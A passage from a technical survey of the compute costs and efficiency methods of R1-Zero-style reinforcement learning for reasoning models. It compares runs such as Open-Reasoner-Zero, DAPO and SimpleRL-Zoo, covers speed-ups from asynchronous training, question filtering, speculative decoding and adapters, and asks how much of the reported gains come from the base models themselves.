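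The confusion is understandable, because DeepSeek hadn't published R1-Zero's batch size when Open-Reasoner-Zero came out, and a training step can mean either a round of generation or a weight update. R1-Zero's training made 16 updates from every 8,192 answers. If DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run did the same, its 10,000 updates needed 625 rounds of generation, about half of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 1,200. The number of answers is a better measure of compute than either kind of step, but it doesn't account for their length, which may have differed greatly between runs.

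Open-Reasoner-Zero reached the same accuracy with an eighth as many policy updates, each based on far more answers. This suggests that a few well-averaged updates can improve a model as much as many noisy ones, but making fewer updates doesn't save any generation time.

### What ByteDance changed

*DAPO* lists the AIME score after each of ByteDance's changes to ordinary GRPO, in the order the team added them.

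| Setup | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Leave unfinished answers out of the update | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token the same weight | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Two of the changes deal with answers that reach or approach the length limit. By default, an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. ByteDance first left these answers out of the update. It later added a penalty that rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at the limit of 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

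The clipping change counters a loss of variety in the model's answers. In ByteDance's first runs, the answers to some questions soon became almost identical. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, training gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to beyond 1.2% within one batch, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Common tokens therefore gain probability more easily than rare ones that might start a new line of reasoning. Raising the limit to 1.28 let rare tokens gain more probability and kept the answers more varied.

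Open-Reasoner-Zero did not use this change, possibly because it made only one policy update per batch, so clipping never took effect. ByteDance made 16 updates per batch, as DeepSeek did, and the later ones could reach the clipping limit. This would explain why Open-Reasoner-Zero reached about 50% with plain PPO while ByteDance needed five changes to GRPO. But the two runs also used different data, only Open-Reasoner-Zero had a critic, and neither group tested the other's method.

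ByteDance used many fewer problems, about 17,000, and went through them more than nine times. All the problems have whole-number answers, because those are easy to check. Where the original answer was something like 11 − 2√6, a language model rewrote the question to ask for the sum of the three numbers in that answer, 19.

The 2.6 million answers in the table include only those used in an update. The ByteDance team argues that replacing discarded groups adds little time, because a round of generation lasts as long as its longest answers and the engines can generate replacements while those are still running. But the published algorithm samples a batch, filters it and samples again if too few groups remain, so the extra rounds start only after the longest answers have finished. Even so, the team reports that total training time hardly changed, since the run needed fewer updates to reach the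 same accuracy.

### GPU-hours for Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu and colleagues don't report the hardware or the running time in their paper, so the cost has to be estimated. Akgül and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter run cost $103,000, which is 38,000 to 41,000 H100-hours at the rental prices they used ($2.49 to $2.69 per H100-hour). They took the time per step from SimpleRL-Zoo and multiplied it by 1.5 to 2 to allow for the critic. The training scripts they cite are for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

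The estimate starts from SimpleRL-Zoo's 32-billion-parameter run, which took 2,304 H100-hours. If that run lasted about 100 iterations of 8,192 answers, 1,200 steps of the same size would take 27,600 H100-hours. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 41,500 H100-hours, or $103,000 at the lower price.

The allowance for the critic is probably the easiest part to check. Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic starts from the same base model as the policy but shares no weights with it. For each token, the critic uses 2N FLOP for the forward pass that makes its prediction and 6N for training, the same as the policy uses to generate the token and train on it. The critic therefore doubles the arithmetic, but it writes no text, so it adds nothing to the generation phase, which is the slowest.

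If critic and policy process tokens at the same speed, the critic adds about four-thirds of the time that the policy's own update takes. The effect on the total depends on how much of the time goes into generation:

| Generation's share of the step without a critic | Step time with a critic |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 66% | 1.45 times |
| 90% | 1.13 times |

A factor of 2 would require unusually fast generation. In tests by Chang and colleagues, where generation took 74% of a GRPO step, a PPO step took only about 12% longer than a GRPO step. Factors from 1.13 to 2 give an estimate of 31,000 to 55,000 H100-hours for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

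Answer length widens the true range. SimpleRL-Zoo stopped answers at 8,192 tokens and trained for a twelfth as many steps, so Open-Reasoner-Zero's answers were probably longer on average. Answers twice as long would at least double the generation time. But SimpleRL-Zoo's largest run used its GPUs inefficiently, at about 10 GPU-seconds per answer, and StepFun's software may have been faster. Open-Reasoner-Zero's run most likely took tens of thousands of H100-hours, and the available evidence is too limited for a more exact figure.

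Akgül's group estimates that training Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter model cost $6,300, or roughly 2,500 H100-hours, about ten times the cost of SimpleRL-Zoo's run on the same base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero reports an AIME score of 17.9% at this size, and SimpleRL-Zoo reports 15.6%. At 32 billion parameters, the scores are 48.1% and 27.2%. The test methods differed, but Open-Reasoner-Zero's longer training seems to have helped the larger model much more.

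*DAPO* doesn't give hardware or running time either. At SimpleRL-Zoo's 10 GPU-seconds per answer, the 2.6 million answers used in updates would take about 7,200 H100-hours. The real figure was probably higher, because ByteDance allowed answers two and a half times as long and generated extra answers that it discarded.

### A run from 2026 with published hours

The best source for a measured cost is *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study of code generation from Meta and two French research institutions. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems with 256 H100s for about 44 hours, or 11,264 GPU-hours. At $2.49 per GPU-hour, that costs about $28,000.

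This run started from a Meta model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so it wasn't zero RL, and the model didn't have to learn to reason at length from scratch. The run's 8,000 steps can't be compared with the steps of the other runs because, in at least the group's 7-billion-parameter runs, a batch holds a set number of tokens instead of a set number of answers. The figure therefore applies to one current training run of this size, not to a repeat of Open-Reasoner-Zero.

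The setup draws on work from 2025, using a version of GRPO with ByteDance's wider clipping range and no critic or reference model. It skips groups of answers that provide no training signal. Half of the GPUs generate answers of up to 32,768 tokens while the other half train the model, and the generating half receives new weights every four steps. Because generation and training overlap, the trainer need not sit idle whenever one answer runs long.

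Runs in which the model could use tools used less compute. When the model could run Python code while reasoning, 8,000 steps took about 18 hours on the same hardware, or 4,608 GPU-hours. A run in which it used a command line took 4,096 GPU-hours for 4,000 steps.

### Which runs fit on university hardware

The table converts the GPU-hours into running time on one server with eight H100s and on a cluster of 64, assuming the same speed per GPU and no interruptions.

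| Run | H100-hours | On 8 H100s | On 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32B | 2,304 | 12 days | 1.5 days |
| ByteDance | at least 7,200 (estimate) | at least 5 weeks | at least 5 days |
| Meta, without tools | 11,264 | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 31,000 to 55,000 (estimate) | 5 to 9 months | 3 to 5 weeks |

Even when the training time is acceptable, a single server is short of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 512 of the server's 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Generation needs another 64 gigabytes for a 16-bit copy of the weights, which leaves 64 for the KV cache. Qwen2.5-32B stores about 262 kilobytes per token, so the cache holds only 12 answers of 20,000 tokens at a time. Moving the training state to the server's ordinary memory during generation frees up space but takes time. Open-Reasoner-Zero's software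 moves data in and out of GPU memory in this way, and its training also uses a critic that needs another 512 gigabytes.

A university with 64 H100s could in principle host any of these runs, and the HKUST group used that many for SimpleRL-Zoo. A run like Meta's would need such a cluster for a week, which is a large but possible request. Open-Reasoner-Zero would occupy the whole cluster for about a month, and StepFun provided the computing resources for the actual run. None of the runs that reached about 50% on the AIME came from a university working alone.

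Finding a recipe takes more compute than repeating it. ByteDance's table of changes has six rows, each of which presumably required its own run with the 32-billion-parameter model. At 7,200 H100-hours per run, the total would be about 43,000 H100-hours. Meta's study compared six versions of the reward, so the runs without tools took 67,584 GPU-hours by themselves. Adding the tool and command-line experiments and their preparation brings the total for the 32-billion-parameter model to about 130,000 GPU-hours, more than the 101,000 H800-hours that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. That total does not appear to include the runs that Zheng and colleagues repeated with different random seeds.

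## How small-budget runs are made cheaper

A group with few GPUs can run the same rollouts in fewer GPU-hours or get the same improvement from fewer rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues sort 80 published methods into these two categories. A group can also start from a model that someone else has already trained to reason, or train only a small part of the weights.

### Generating while updating

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until the last answer is finished, and the engines that generate answers then wait while the trainer updates the policy. Asynchronous training removes both waits by having some GPUs generate answers while others update the policy, as in Meta's 32-billion-parameter run. In AReaL, one such system, the engines interrupt unfinished answers when new weights arrive and continue them with the new weights, so a single answer may contain text from several versions of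 the policy. Gholipour and colleagues list a throughput gain of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, with no loss of accuracy, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Overlapping the phases mainly saves time that GPUs would otherwise spend waiting. In the earlier example with one 64,000-token straggler, a step took 554 seconds, and for 233 of those the GPU worked on the straggler alone. If other answers had filled that time, the step would have taken about 321 seconds, making it 1.7 times as fast. Without the straggler, overlapping would have saved almost no time.

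The trainer may learn from answers that an older policy wrote. The usual correction is to weight each token by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much, because the current policy is more likely to write it than the old one was.

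The correction gets noisier as the two policies diverge. A common way to measure this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where the w are the ratios. Four samples with ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 are equivalent to about 3.9 fresh ones. Four with ratios of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 are equivalent to only about 1.2, because one of them accounts for nearly the whole update. Clipping limits the influence of extreme ratios but ignores part of the data.

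Most systems limit the lag, the number of model updates between generating an answer and training on it. LlamaRL allows a lag of one update, and Laminar allows up to four. VCPO lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size shrinks, and the VCPO paper reports stable training at a lag of up to 128 updates. Gholipour and colleagues found no two methods that had been compared at the same lag, so it isn't known how much each extra update reduces accuracy.

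He and colleagues accept a lag of one step as harmless but object to fully asynchronous training. They point out that it trains on stale answers, makes the engines recompute the KV cache of every unfinished answer after each weight update, and discards answers over the lag limit. They were presenting a rival system, but the extra work is real. A lag of one step looks like the safer choice for a group that can't afford to repeat a failed run.

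Separating generation from training also lets a group use hardware that would otherwise be hard to use. University clusters often mix several generations of GPU, and generating answers depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. AReaL-Hex assigns each phase to the cards that suit it, and its throughput was 1.31 to 1.50 times that of AReaL. RLBoost adds cheap rented GPUs that the provider can take back at any time. It uses them only for generation, so losing one interrupts some answers but not a whole update. Throughput increased by a factor of 1.51 to 1.97. Part of that increase came from the extra GPUs, so the method saves money and waiting time but not necessarily GPU-hours.

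### Generating and training engines disagree

Even without any lag, the generating software and the training software give slightly different probabilities for the same token from the same weights, because they use different low-level routines, group the calculations differently and may round numbers differently. The trainer then treats each answer as if the current policy had generated it, when in effect it came from a slightly different one.

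The difference is small for one token but builds up over a long answer. If the two engines' probabilities differed by a random 1% per token, their probabilities for a whole 10,000-token answer would typically differ by a factor of about 2.7 (on a logarithmic scale, the errors add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and e¹ ≈ 2.7). According to Gholipour and colleagues, asynchronous training can amplify the mismatch and make training unstable.

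One remedy is to save the generating engine's probabilities and use them as the denominator of the importance ratio. Another is to make both engines calculate the same way. The trainer can also reject tokens or answers with extreme ratios.

Some methods store numbers in fewer bits to speed up generation, even though this widens the mismatch between generation and training. In the survey's comparison, FP8-RL generated text in 8-bit precision with 44% more throughput and corrected for the mismatch with importance ratios. Jet-RL used 8-bit precision for both phases to keep them consistent. This made generation 1.33 times as fast and the complete training step 1.16 times as fast, but accuracy fell by about 1%. A100s lack this 8-bit number format, so neither method helps a group that uses them. QaRL stored the weights in 4 bits during generation and made each step 1.3 times as fast on eight H800s.

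### Training on short answers first

Dividing the answers more evenly among GPUs saves little if every update still has to wait for the longest one. SortedRL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, updates the policy before the longest answers exist. It works as follows:

1. The controller loads a group of questions larger than the engine can process at once, for example 512 questions for 128 places.
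2. Whenever an answer finishes, another question takes its place, so the engine stays full.
3. Once enough answers are ready, generation stops and the trainer updates the policy on them. These are mostly short answers.
4. The engine returns to the unfinished questions with the new weights. It loads no new questions until it has used up the whole group.

In the on-policy mode, the system discards unfinished answers and restarts them, so every answer comes from the current policy. In the partial mode, it keeps the text written so far and the token probabilities needed for the importance ratio, then continues from there.

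In a test with 512 answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the share of empty slots in the engine fell from 74% to 5.8% in the on-policy mode and 3.4% in the partial mode, but throughput rose by only 7.6% and 39.5%, respectively. This is partly because a fuller engine has more KV cache to read, which slows each decoding step. The on-policy mode also has to generate some text twice.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on ByteDance's mathematics problems and compared the results after 600 updates.

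| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.7% | 76.2% | 95.2% |
| SortedRL, partial | 20.8% | 79.0% | 93.6% |
| SortedRL, on-policy | 23.3% | 79.2% | 92.0% |

The advertised 18.4% improvement on the AIME is relative and corresponds to 3.6 percentage points. Part of it probably comes from fresher data rather than from the sorting, since the ordinary run made four updates from each round of 512 answers, while the on-policy mode generated new answers for every update. GSM8K scores moved in the opposite direction, and the paper doesn't explain why.

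Sorting by length can go wrong because length is related to difficulty. Without the rule about finishing each group, training used mostly short answers, and the model soon stopped improving on logic puzzles. Very large groups caused a similar problem. The partial mode was faster than the on-policy mode, but with it, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to these puzzles became extremely long and its accuracy collapsed permanently. The on-policy mode was stable and needed 41% fewer samples than ordinary training to reach the same score.

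### Using earlier answers as drafts

DeepSeek used speculative decoding to speed up R1-Zero's longest answers. In this technique, a fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass. When memory speed is the limit, this pass takes little longer than generating one token. The model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If each of four guesses has an 80% chance of acceptance once the earlier ones have been accepted, a pass produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 ≈ 3.4 tokens on average.

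With the right acceptance rule, guessing leaves the probabilities of the answers exactly the same, so the trainer needs no correction. The only risk is wasted computation.

During reinforcement learning, a model often answers a question much as it did before, so its earlier answers can supply guesses about what it will write next. SRT, the method of Chang and colleagues, stores the earlier answers to each question in a tree. During generation, it finds the longest stretch of recent text that also appears in the tree and proposes the continuations that most often followed it. The tree fits in ordinary computer memory, and the method needs no second model. SRT adds new answers to the tree while the engine is still writing them, so they can also supply guesses for the other answers in the group.

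The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. ReTool trains a model to use tools over several turns.

| Algorithm | Generation per step, before and after (seconds) | Generation speed-up | Step speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.5 → 15.2 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| GRPO | 31.8 → 15.4 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| ByteDance's algorithm | 44.1 → 31.5 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| ReTool | 49.0 → 28.7 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

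The update takes as long as before, so the complete step speeds up less than generation does. The gain is smallest for ByteDance's algorithm. Its timings suggest larger batches, which leave less spare computing capacity for checking guesses. SuffixDecoding, a similar method that wasn't designed for reinforcement learning, made generation 42% slower in that run. Chang and colleagues also propose using idle GPUs to generate practice answers that would enlarge the tree, but they tested this only in a simulation.

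RhymeRL, from He and colleagues, combines drafts from earlier answers with scheduling. The team found that 75 to 95% of the tokens in an answer could be reused from the previous pass through the questions. The ranking of questions by answer length was also stable, with only 2 to 4% of answers changing rank significantly. RhymeRL uses the old ranking to predict which answers will be long and gives each GPU a mix of long and short work across neighbouring steps. The team reports a speed-up of up to 2.6 times in production training on dozens to over a thousand GPUs.

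These savings depend on the model seeing the same questions again. RhymeRL was built for runs that make 50 to 100 passes through their questions. SimpleRL-Zoo used each question about 13 times, so it would have had plenty of earlier answers to use as drafts. Open-Reasoner-Zero used most of its questions only once, and for those the drafts could have come only from other answers in the same group. Drafts also fail more often when the policy changes quickly, as it does early in training.

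### Skipping questions that give no signal

ByteDance's filtering method generates every group of answers before discarding the groups that are all right or all wrong. GRESO uses less compute by predicting which questions will be uninformative and not generating answers to them. It bases the prediction on each question's past rewards, which the trainer already has. In its developers' tests, GRESO needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts, generation was 2.4 times as fast, and the whole training run was 2.0 times as fast. Accuracy was about the same, at 61.5% compared with 61.3%.

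Such savings depend heavily on which method is used as the baseline. KGPS, which models how each question's difficulty changes during training, used 83% fewer rollouts than ByteDance's sampling. If ByteDance's sampling takes five rounds of generation per update, as in the earlier example, KGPS takes slightly less than one. Ordinary GRPO also takes one round, although part of it is wasted.

A test by Jiang and colleagues supports this caution. When they gave GRESO and ordinary GRPO the same rollout budget, GRESO's average over six mathematics tests was lower for three of four models and practically equal for the fourth. With about twice as many rollouts, GRESO did better than GRPO on all four. The team was promoting another method, so the comparison isn't neutral.

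Filtering also changes what the model learns. If a filter keeps question x with probability w(x), the model trains on a distribution proportional to w(x)d(x), where d(x) is the original distribution of questions. The model may get worse at easy questions that the filter has removed, and only retesting it on them would reveal this. A question that is too hard now may become useful later, so GRESO keeps revising its estimates, and some other methods sample fewer answers to unpromising questions instead of skipping them.

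### Giving more answers to informative questions

A filter that relies on past rewards can't do much during the first pass through the questions, because it has no rewards to use yet. Jiang and colleagues found that the model learns most during this pass. In their runs with 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, the first pass produced about 80% of the final gain on validation questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a larger set of problems, the first pass produced about as much gain as the next six combined.

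VIGOR needs no history. It starts each training step with two answers per question and keeps the half of the questions whose rewards vary most. Those questions get four more answers each. The half of them with the most varied rewards then get eight more each, and half of those, chosen the same way, get sixteen more. This averages eight answers per question, the same as in the GRPO baseline.

| Share of the questions | Answers per question |
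|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 6 |
| 1/8 | 14 |
| 1/8 | 30 |

The variance of the rewards for a question limits how much that question can change the policy. If a fraction p of a group's answers is correct, the advantage formula gives each correct answer (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and each wrong one −p/√(p(1 − p)). The average absolute advantage is then 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 when half of the answers are correct, 0.6 when 10% are, and 0 when all or none are. The team proves that the size of the update is at most proportional to this average. A large update isn't necessarily useful, but in the team's experiments, choosing questions by reward variance also worked better than choosing them by difficulty or at random.

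VIGOR needed up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO to reach a target accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. With Qwen3-8B on programming problems, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer. Its final mathematics averages were only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points above GRPO's, and it solved 45.7% of the programming problems, compared with GRPO's 44.0%. When one method levels off just below another, the measured saving in rollouts depends heavily on the target score the researchers choose.

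Two answers also give only a rough indication of whether a question should be dropped. When the model solves a question half of the time, both answers get the same result in half of all cases, which makes the question look uninformative. This happens about 90% of the time for a question the model solves only 5% of the time. VIGOR is therefore likely to drop hard questions early, even though they need many answers before a correct one turns up. It also generates answers in four rounds, and each round can be held up by its slowest answer. This added almost no time on eight GH200s, but Jiang and colleagues note that generation time follows the number of answers only when batches are large enough.

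### Raising the length limit in stages

DeepScaleR, a project from early 2025, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters while raising the limit on answer length from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. An answer that reaches the limit without finishing takes three times as many decoding steps at 24,000 tokens as at 8,000, and about nine times as much reading of the KV cache. Short limits therefore save the most compute while the model still writes many such answers.

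The run took about 3,800 A100-hours and cost about $4,500, or $1.18 per hour. It raised the model's AIME score from 28.8% to 43.1%. Gholipour and colleagues compare the 3,800 hours with 70,000 for training at full length from the start, which is about 18 times as many. But the 70,000 is an estimate, not a measurement from an actual run, and nobody knows what score such a run would have reached.

Even with this saving, the run used the equivalent of 1,200 to 2,400 H100-hours, which is a lot for a small model. Training SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter model took 240. Longer answers probably account for much of the difference.

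A short token limit also changes which methods training rewards. Suppose a model can solve a problem 40% of the time with a quick method that fits into 8,000 tokens, and 60% of the time with a more thorough one that needs 15,000. Under an 8,000-token limit, the thorough method always fails, so training favours the quick one. The model can learn longer methods in DeepScaleR's later stages, which have higher limits, but only if it still tries them.

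ESPO stops generating individual answers that look likely to fail. It cut generated tokens by more than 20%, and the AIME score was 46.3%, compared with 45.3% for ordinary training. Stopping the same share of answers at random gave a score of 42.4%, so the choice of which answers to stop mattered. However, ESPO also stopped 2.7% of answers that would have been correct. Stopping early is harder to justify for agents, whose success may depend on the last action.

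### Starting from a distilled model

DeepScaleR owes much of its result to its starting point, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from R1's training pipeline. Open-RS, also from 2025, started from the same model and used 96 A40-hours, equivalent to running four A40s for a day. An A40 has about a third of an A100's memory bandwidth and half its arithmetic speed. Adjusted for that difference, Open-RS used about 1% as much compute as DeepScaleR. Akgül and colleagues describe Open-RS as GRPO on a tight compute budget.

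Both projects started from a model that had already learned to write long reasoning from a stronger model's answers (distillation), so neither is zero RL. DeepScaleR's starting model scored 28.8% on the AIME, while SimpleRL-Zoo's 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 4.2% after all of its reinforcement learning. The two began from different versions of Qwen, but a gap that large must come mostly from the distillation.

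The low GPU-hour totals also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. DeepSeek used 147,000 H800-hours to produce R1, on top of the compute used to train V3. Training the small model on R1's reasoning took far less. Two or three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens of examples take about 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 170 to 260 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed. A university group can use the finished model for free, just as it can use a free base model, so 96 A40-hours is a fair figure for the group's own compute, but not for the compute needed to teach a base model to reason.

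Runs that start from a model that already reasons can't test DeepSeek's claim that long reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning alone. Often, though, a group only wants to know how to improve such a model, and these runs can test that.

### Training only a small adapter

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory that training needs by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a correction to them. At rank 32, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix is the product of a 4,096 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 4,096 matrix. Together, these two contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

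Full training of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 gigabytes of memory before the model generates anything. With an adapter, the frozen weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the adapter and its training state add about half a gigabyte. Training then fits on a single GPU, with room for the KV cache.

The saving in time is much smaller. The trainer no longer calculates how each original weight should change, which cuts the update from about 6N to 4N FLOP per token, but generation takes as long as before. In the worked example without a straggler, the update would take 73 seconds instead of 109, which would shorten the whole step by only 11%, from 316 to 280 seconds.

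Akgül and colleagues tested whether adapters can learn as well as full training. They used four base models, each paired with a version of it trained with full reinforcement learning. They trained a rank-32 adapter on each base model to imitate its trained version, using only 100 problems. The adapters had 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the models, yet they matched the trained versions' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

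This shows that a small adapter can hold the changes reinforcement learning made to these models. It remains unclear whether reinforcement learning would have found the same solution if it could change only the adapter, because the adapter here copied a finished model. On that question, Akgül and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reinforcement learning with adapters matched full training.

This result makes sense, at least for short runs, because a right-or-wrong score contains at most one bit of information. SimpleRL-Zoo's 819,200 rollouts therefore gave the trainer at most about 100 kilobytes of information from rewards. An adapter with 20 million 16-bit numbers takes up 40 megabytes, so the adapter's capacity is unlikely to be the limit. The evidence is weaker for longer runs and for tests harder than MATH-500 and GSM8K. A group that wants to copy a published result exactly would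 still need full training.

### Why the speed-ups can't be multiplied

Of the 80 methods in the survey, 50 have reported gains only in running speed, 17 only in how much they learn from the same rollouts, and 12 in both. The remaining method has a claimed gain without a number. Gholipour and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to what researchers chose to measure. Teams that build asynchronous systems usually measure throughput, even though stale answers can increase the number of rollouts a run needs. Teams that filter questions often count the rollouts they save but don't time the run.

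Combining methods with speed-ups of 1.7, 2 and 2.3 times in one run can give less than their product of almost 8, because several of the methods remove the same waste. In the worked example with the straggler, a scheduler that filled all of the waiting time would cut the step from 554 to 321 seconds, a gain of 1.73 times. Speculative decoding that doubled the speed of the straggler's final stretch would save about 117 seconds, a gain of 1.27 times. A run with both would gain only about 1.73 times, rather than the product of 2.2, because the scheduler leaves no final stretch to speed up.

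Methods can also interfere with each other. Asynchronous training increases the difference between the current policy and the earlier answers used as drafts, so fewer drafts pass the check. Filtering makes the same questions come up less often, which leaves fewer drafts to use. Methods that tackle different problems should combine better, but researchers have rarely tested this. The survey divides the methods into seven families and found measurements of the added gain for only two of the 21 possible pairs. In one of these, the TailSieve system ran 1.67 times as fast with its scheduling alone and 2.59 times as fast with speculative decoding as well.

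The published numbers also refer to different things:

- **The comparison system.** StreamRL was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as a widely used system, but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline that its own developers built.
- **The part of the step.** DORA made generation up to 8.2 times as fast and the complete training run 2.12 times.
- **The setup.** HybridFlow's gains ranged from 1.53 to 20.57 times across different arrangements of a single system. LlamaRL's gain of 10.7 times comes from a model with 405 billion parameters on 1,024 H100s and says little about a 7-billion-parameter model on one server.

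Gholipour and colleagues recommend measuring the combined effect of two methods by comparing four runs: one with neither method, one with each alone and one with both. For SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter recipe, that would take up to 960 H100-hours. Exact speculative decoding doesn't change what the model learns, so a group can test it with much less compute by timing a few steps at different stages of training. Filtering, stale answers and length limits do change what the model learns, so testing them requires complete runs.

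## How much of the gain comes from the base model

When a cheap run raises a test score, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or it may have become more consistent at something it could already do, picked up the expected answer format, or drawn on test problems it had seen in pretraining. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. Most replications of R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5 base models, which could already do much of what the training seemed to teach them.

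### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH problems to six base models before any reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the models, including R1-Zero's starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, sometimes wrote passages reconsidering their work. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote that it was overthinking the problem and started again. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but the answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

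Small models show the same pattern. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found self-reflection on the MATH500 test in the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, though far less often than in the version distilled from R1. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites a report that self-verification emerged during zero RL on a trillion-parameter model, but notes that the report doesn't include how often the base model self-verified.

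*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested whether these starting habits matter by training Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown puzzles, using TinyZero's code and the same settings. Both models began with similarly low accuracy, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had been much more likely to check its results, abandon failed attempts, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target.

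The group then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed these behaviours, written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. Two further tests narrowed down the reason:

- **Placeholder text.** Fine-tuning on meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.
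- **Wrong solutions.** Fine-tuning on solutions that showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones.

The group changed the habits and kept the training the same, so the result is good evidence that the habits caused the difference, at least for one puzzle and models of this size. It also means that in TinyZero's $30 demonstration, Qwen2.5-3B learned to make good use of searching and checking habits it already had.

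A base model that rarely checks its work can still learn to do so through reinforcement learning. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B went from almost never checking its work to checking it in about half of its answers, without prior supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare behaviour as long as it appears in some successful answers.

### Prompts that hide what a model can do

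Liu's group also found that Qwen's scores depend heavily on the prompt. The table shows scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four prompts, before any reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 3.3 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat format | 16.7 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 20.0 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

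(The paper prints the last AIME score as 0.2, but its average of 38.2 works out only if the score is 20.0.)

A run that started from DeepSeek's prompt could gain 38 points just by recovering ability that the prompt had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers of the Qwen models pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, the models resemble fine-tuned ones, and training them isn't quite zero RL, which applies RL to a base model without fine-tuning it first.

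In the group's own run, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME from 6 of 30 problems, the untrained model's result with its best prompt, to 13 (43.3%). The run took 27 hours on eight A100s, or 216 A100-hours. It used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Because dividing by length can favour long wrong answers, the group argues that some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may come from the formula rather than from deeper reasoning.

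### Random rewards also raised Qwen's scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether an answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

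*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with similar results. Random rewards and rewards for certain wrong answers clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The fine-tuned version of the Qwen model improved only slightly.

Shao's group argues that random rewards can teach a model something because of clipping. Without it, the updates should cancel out on average, since a coin toss is as likely to give an answer a positive advantage as a negative one. Suppose that several updates on one batch have raised a token's probability from 1% to 1.3%, which is above the usual upper limit of 1.2 times its old probability. Clipping then blocks further increases when the advantage is positive but still allows decreases when it is negative, so the average push is downwards. A token that starts at 90% avoids this bias because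 its probability can't rise to 1.2 times its old value.

Clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style that resembles program code, and using that style more often would raise its scores if the model answers more accurately that way. This explanation applies only when training makes more than one update per batch, because clipping has no effect on the first update.

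Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* describes the view that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

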